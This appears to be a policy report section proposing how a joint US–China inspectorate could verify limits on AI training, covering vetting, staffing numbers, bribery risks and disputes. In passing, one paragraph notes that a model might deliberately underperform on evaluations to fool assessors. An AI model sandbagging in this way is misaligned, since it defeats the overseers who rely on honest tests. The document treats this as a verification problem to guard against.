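| US–Russian missile treaties | Each government | The host: START inspectors on narrow grounds, resident monitors freely | Citizens of the inspecting state only | Escorts, covers and equipment checks | Russia closed its bases in 2022 |
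| UNSCOM | Mostly their own governments | Iraq had no veto | None | Promises the UN could not enforce | The United States used it to eavesdrop |
| UNMOVIC | The UN | Iraq had no veto | None, but a wide geographical spread | Narrow mandate; one office handled intelligence | The United States invaded Iraq |
| ABACC | Employers at home, though ABACC chose who went | A joint Commission approved the list | Each country's citizens inspect the other country | Panels around the centrifuges | No serious test so far |
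| Korean commission | Four governments | Each side chose two of the four countries | Countries that had not fought in Korea | Fixed posts and escorts | Deadlock and spying charges |
| North Korea panel | The UN, on short contracts | UN appointed them after consulting the sanctions committee | None in writing; the same governments kept their seats | Weak, as drafts often leaked | Russia vetoed its renewal |

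Governments gave up the right to refuse inspectors at will only when they controlled nearly everything the inspectors saw, or had just lost a war. Where refusing was easy, a government in a dispute could remove the most expert inspectors. Neither UN contracts nor equal numbers saved an inspectorate once a powerful government wanted to end it. Some of the worst known breaches of secrecy involved equipment and networks, which no nationality rule covers.

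### Who does which job

This illustrative plan assumes that the United States and China have capped the size of training runs, banned some kinds of research and put their 20 largest data centres, ten in each country, under permanent monitoring. The numbers are round, and negotiators would change them.

Mixed teams of three count the chips at each data centre, with one American, one Chinese and one third-country inspector on duty at all times. They check serial numbers and seals, watch repairs, and record what enters and leaves. Mixing nationalities guards against false reports in either direction. Any inspector can report a discrepancy alone, so the team cannot deadlock as the Korean teams did.

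A third-country national leads each routine visit, in which inspectors compare training records with the hardware and question staff. The American and Chinese members see only totals, such as how many chips a job used and for how long. If the totals do not match, only the leader may open the detailed record. The leader also handles objections to questions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may object that a question to its staff is irrelevant. If the leader disagrees, the host receives the question in writing, and the inspectors may record any refusal to answer. An American company would find it easier to accept such a question from a Brazilian leader than from a Chinese one.

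Twenty assessors, all third-country nationals accepted by both governments, judge code and models. They work in pairs in a controlled room at the company, on its computers, and may not bring in devices or take out notes. They may also watch the company test a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests such observation as an improvement on relying on companies' own reports, but warns that inspectors need enough access to be sure the company is testing the right model, which may be hard to reconcile with security.

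A company might also make its model underperform on purpose, or the model might do so itself. Assessors would need considerable skill to notice, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that proving a test reliable may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. Excluding Americans and Chinese from the room therefore weakens the test, but the plan still excludes them because leaked code would do more lasting damage.

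### Vetting, step by step

Suppose a Brazilian engineer applies to inspect data centres. The inspectorate first checks the engineer against criteria that both governments have agreed and published. These could cover hidden debts, payments from AI companies, criminal convictions and recent work for an intelligence service. They would not cover loyalty to either government.

The United States and Russia have agreed on common criteria for selecting people before. In January 2002 the partners in the International Space Station adopted joint principles for choosing its crews, according to SpaceNews. *NASA Releases Space Traveler Guidelines* (Cowing, 2002) lists grounds for disqualification that include dishonest conduct, false statements during selection and drug abuse. Each country certified its own nominees, and the others could object. The precedent is modest because the partners mainly wanted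 to avoid embarrassing one another. One of the grounds was "notoriously disgraceful conduct", and two NASA officials could not explain what it meant. An AI inspectorate would need tighter definitions, since each government would have a motive to stretch a vague one.

Washington and Beijing then investigate the engineer separately, using their own records, and neither has to show the other its file. Each has 60 days to object, and silence counts as acceptance, as it does at the OPCW. Some good candidates will not apply because they do not want two foreign intelligence services investigating them.

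Each government may refuse up to a fifth of the candidates without giving reasons, which lets it act on secret information. To refuse more, it must cite one of the common criteria and defend the refusal before an appeal panel. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only that a state accept a "sufficient" number of inspectors to allow for availability and rotation, and states can easily disagree about how many that is.

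The quota on refusals applies separately to each speciality. Suppose a list of 500 candidates includes 40 experts on training records. A single quota of 100 refusals would let one government reject all 40, while a 20% quota for each speciality would limit it to eight. Iran's removal of the IAEA's enrichment specialists in 2023 shows the risk of leaving a speciality unprotected.

Assessors are an exception. Because assessors see the most valuable secrets, either government may refuse any number of them without giving a reason. But once both governments have accepted an assessor, that person serves a fixed four-year term.

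Candidates who pass join the active staff or a reserve of 60 (20 Americans, 20 Chinese and 20 third-country nationals). Reservists analyse records at headquarters and make random visits to smaller sites to stay in practice. If the inspectorate began training a replacement only after a refusal, it would lose a lot of time. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told reporters after Iran's refusals that inspectors take a long time to gain the experience and skill they need, according to Newsday.

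The plan lets each government later withdraw its acceptance of up to 15 inspectors a year without explanation, and each withdrawal takes effect after 30 days. If both governments used their full allowance, they would remove 30 people a year, and the reserve could replace about two years' losses. As at the OPCW, a host cannot remove anyone from a team once the inspectorate has announced the visit.

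All inspectors declare their own and their spouses' income, debts and shares every year. The declarations go to an auditor who does not answer to the head of inspections. Neither government sees them, because a list of inspectors with money troubles would help anyone trying to recruit a spy.

After leaving, chip counters may not work for an AI company for one year, and assessors may not work for an AI company or a government for three years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so most of what an assessor remembers should be out of date within three years. The inspectorate compensates former assessors during the ban. If five of the 20 assessors leave each year, 15 former assessors will be under the ban at any time, and paying each of them $500,000 a year will cost $7.5 million a year. But the inspectorate could do little if a former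 assessor's own government ignored the ban.

An appeal panel hears disputes about refusals beyond the quota and about alleged misconduct. Each government names one member, and the chair comes from a list that both approved before any dispute arose. A government that accuses a serving inspector of spying must show the panel its evidence. If the evidence is too secret to share, the government can instead use one of its 15 unexplained withdrawals, but not against an inspector who has reported a violation at one of its sites in the past year. When the two governments disagree, the chair decides alone. Governments can accept this more easily than a neutral tie-breaker on violations because the chair is ruling only on one person's job.

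The plan would also need exemptions from American export controls and Chinese travel restrictions.

### How many people it takes

A year has 8,760 hours. An inspector who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks covers 1,760 of them, so filling one seat around the clock takes about five people. Three seats at each of 20 sites make 60 seats, which require 300 inspectors, 100 from each group. The reserve and the assessors bring the total to 380.

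The IAEA has around 300 inspectors for the whole world, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. By comparison, keeping inspectors at 20 data centres day and night is an excessive use of people. If inspectors were present for only 40 hours a week and cameras and sealed recorders covered the remaining hours, filling the same 60 seats would take about 71 people.

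Vetting raises the number of candidates the inspectorate must find. If each government accepts 80% of them and the two decide independently, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) pass both checks. Filling 300 posts then takes about 469 candidates (300 ÷ 0.64). If each government accepts only 50%, 25% pass and the inspectorate needs 1,200 candidates.

The two governments would probably not decide independently. The share of people who pass is 100% minus each government's refusal rate, plus the share whom both refused, since they were subtracted twice. The table gives the results for 300 posts.

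| Each government accepts | Nobody is refused by both | Independent decisions | Both refuse the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% pass; 500 candidates needed | 64% pass; 469 needed | 80% pass; 375 needed |
| 50% | Nobody passes | 25% pass; 1,200 needed | 50% pass; 600 needed |

Refusals based on the common criteria will overlap, since both governments would reject, for example, a gambler with hidden debts. Those based on suspected loyalties will overlap much less. Washington might refuse engineers who studied in Beijing, while Beijing refused those who worked in California, and many of the best candidates will have done one or the other. The quota is most useful here because neither government can refuse more than 20% without a reason. At least 60% of the candidates who meet the common criteria will therefore pass, even if the two governments refuse entirely different people.

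The 64% pass rate is probably too low for Americans and Chinese. Beijing would in practice choose the Chinese candidates, since they need its permission to travel, and Washington would probably want similar control over the Americans. Each home government would then accept nearly all its own citizens, and only the other government's check would remove many. Filling the 200 American and Chinese posts at an 80% pass rate requires 250 candidates. The 100 third-country posts still require about 157, for a total of just over 400.

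The assessors could be much harder to find, because no quota limits how many candidates each government can refuse. If each government independently accepted only a fifth of the candidates, 4% would pass, and the inspectorate would need 500 candidates who are neither American nor Chinese to fill 20 posts.

### A bribed third-country inspector

A citizen of a neutral country may have no political reason to lie but can still take a bribe. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the UN let Iraq sell oil under supervision and used a private company, Saybolt, to check how much each tanker loaded. In both May and August 2001, the tanker Essex loaded about 1.8 million barrels that the UN had approved, then more than 200,000 that it had not.

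The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Report on Programme Manipulation* (2005) concluded that Iraq had paid Saybolt's team leader at the port, a Portuguese citizen, $105,819 to conceal the extra oil. He denied it. His salary was $79,200 a year, according to Probe International (2005), so the alleged payments equalled about 16 months' salary.

The inspectors were the only check on quantities at that Iraqi port, whereas flow meters also measured the Iraqi oil leaving from Ceyhan in Turkey. The tanker's captain exposed the scheme. The Independent Inquiry Committee reported that Saybolt then investigated its own employee, relied largely on his account and found nothing improper, and that the UN office in charge adopted that finding. Saybolt did start sealing vessels before they left.

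The plan would cope fairly well with a bribed team leader at a Chinese data centre. The American inspector could report missing chips without the leader's agreement, and the seals and recorders would provide separate evidence. An investigator from outside the inspection department would handle any complaint. Financial declarations would help less, because a careful inspector could hide the money in a relative's account. Higher pay would make a small bribe less tempting, but an AI company with billions of dollars at stake could offer a large one.

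The controlled room is more exposed because no citizen of the rival state is there to object, so the plan picks each pair of assessors by lot shortly before a visit. If two of the 20 assessors have taken bribes, the chance that both members of a pair have is 2/20 × 1/19, or about 0.5%. If five have, it is about 5%. When a pair disagrees, a second pair repeats the work without knowing who said what. Second pairs also recheck a random sample of clean verdicts. The OPCW takes a similar precaution by sending chemical samples analysed off-site to at least two laboratories. A government that could bribe or coerce a large share of the assessors would still defeat the system.

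### A mass refusal during a crisis

Suppose a confrontation over Taiwan leads China to reject every American inspector at once. The plan allows 15 unexplained withdrawals a year, with a 30-day delay, so China would be openly breaking the agreement. Iran, by contrast, was exercising a right when it removed the IAEA's enrichment experts.

Filling the American seats at the ten Chinese sites around the clock normally takes 50 people. The 20 third-country reservists could cover four of those seats around the clock, or all ten for 40 hours a week, which would take only 12 people. Inspections could therefore continue for a while if China objected only to Americans. But the United States would no longer have its own inspectors there, and it might not accept the substitutes for long.

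If China barred all inspectors, no reserve would help. A formal breach puts a government under pressure but does not by itself get inspectors in. Iran has refused the IAEA access to its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, and on 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing it to let inspectors return, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

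Recorders might keep running after the inspectors had left, but nobody could check whether the host had tampered with them. Each side would then rely on its own intelligence gathering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that intelligence work, unlike inspection, may succeed without the other state's cooperation. The agreement could protect some of this work by forbidding interference with satellites, as several American–Soviet treaties did. All ten such clauses that Andersson Sundén and colleagues found in their data are in bilateral agreements. Satellites could show that a data centre was still drawing power but not what it was computing.

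Choussat and Khoja argue that if either country revoked access, the other could still slow its AI development through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. The threat might deter a refusal in quiet times, but carrying it out during a military crisis could make the crisis much worse. A safer response would free each side from the agreement's limits if inspections stopped for more than, say, 30 days. But this would not deter a government that had refused inspectors to escape those limits.

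### A split finding

Suppose a team at a Chinese data centre cannot find 400 chips. The American inspector suspects that China has moved them to a secret site, the Chinese inspector believes they are in a repair workshop, and the third-country leader is unsure. Most arguments about hardware should end with a second team, of different people, going to count. In this case, that team can visit the workshop within two days.

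Whether a training run was forbidden research is harder to settle, because the inspectors may agree on every fact but disagree about the run's purpose. Under the plan, each inspector writes a separate account of what they saw and what they think it means. The host adds its comments, and there is no vote. The OPCW's rules already allow inspectors to attach "differing observations" to a report, although the report stays confidential.

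The two governments then draw their own conclusions. Scher and colleagues also expect this, since their draft has each country run its own verification effort, building on its intelligence services, alongside the joint technical body. Divided reports therefore matter less than they would in a court. But if American inspectors always reported violations in China and Chinese inspectors always denied them, both governments would soon ignore the nationals and read only the leader's account. The leader would then be the most worth bribing or threatening, which is a good reason to choose leaders by lot as well.

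A government that wanted to leave the agreement could also use its own inspector's account as an excuse. The plan cannot prevent that, and requiring unanimity would be worse, because it would let the accused government's inspector block the report.

### An idea the inspector recognises

Suppose a Chinese inspector counting chips in an American data centre notices an unusual pattern of cables. The inspector realises from it that the company has found a more efficient way to divide a training run among thousands of chips. Guards can't detect this knowledge by searching the inspector at the exit. The inspector may feel obliged to report it at home, or may have no safe way to refuse if officials there ask for it.

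The plan makes this less likely. Covers could hide the cable layout except where inspectors had to check a connection, and the inspectorate could recruit data centre technicians who had never designed a training run to count the chips. Less knowledgeable inspectors are also easier to fool, so specialists at headquarters would have to help with anything odd. If an inspector did see too much, the company could ask for that inspector to be transferred to other sites, but the inspector would still know what they had seen.

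Each host should therefore assume that everything a rival national sees will reach that person's government the same day, and decide what to reveal on that basis. The missile treaties worked in much the same way. The plan would only keep rival nationals in places where the host could tolerate the worst possible leak, not prevent leaks altogether.

An Indian or French assessor in the controlled room could recognise a far more valuable idea. The three-year employment ban reduces the risk that the assessor will sell the idea by taking a new job, but not the risk that they will reveal it in a private conversation. The assessors should therefore see code only when totals, automated tests and interviews cannot settle a question.

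### The case for sending each side's own citizens

Party-on-party inspection looks simpler. Americans would inspect Chinese sites and Chinese inspectors would inspect American ones, with no common employer, shared headquarters or neutral leader to bribe. At five people per seat, two seats at each of the 20 sites would need 200 people, 100 from each country. The host would be the only foreign government with a say over the inspectors, and START I showed that rivals can accept narrow grounds for refusing them.

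Each government would also trust its own inspectors' reports, but might never trust a Brazilian inspector's. Neither side would have to share its secrets with citizens of a dozen other countries, some of which have their own AI companies.

Politics may also favor a bilateral arrangement, which might be the only kind that included both rivals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that an international AI agency would probably consist of American allies, without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Other countries might accept a bilateral arrangement too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a country with weak intelligence services might trust the United States to check on China, because the United States would have its own reasons to do so.

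The best reply is that under party-on-party inspection, everyone who reads an American company's code works for the Chinese government, and vice versa. The missile treaties avoided the equivalent problem by never letting inspectors see a warhead's design. An AI agreement could do the same only if its rules did not require anyone to read code. Otherwise, both countries would have to accept large leaks or find a few outsiders they could both tolerate.

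Other countries might trust Washington to expose Chinese cheating, but not trust either government to expose a violation both were committing. Third-country inspectors would give these countries some independent evidence, provided the inspectors' reports did not go only to the two rivals.

The case for party-on-party inspection seems stronger for an agreement that only required counting chips. It would need fewer people, could start sooner and would rely on arrangements that the United States and Russia used for decades. The parties to the agreement could add third-country leaders if disputes became frequent, and would need the assessors only if they later agreed on rules about research or model abilities.
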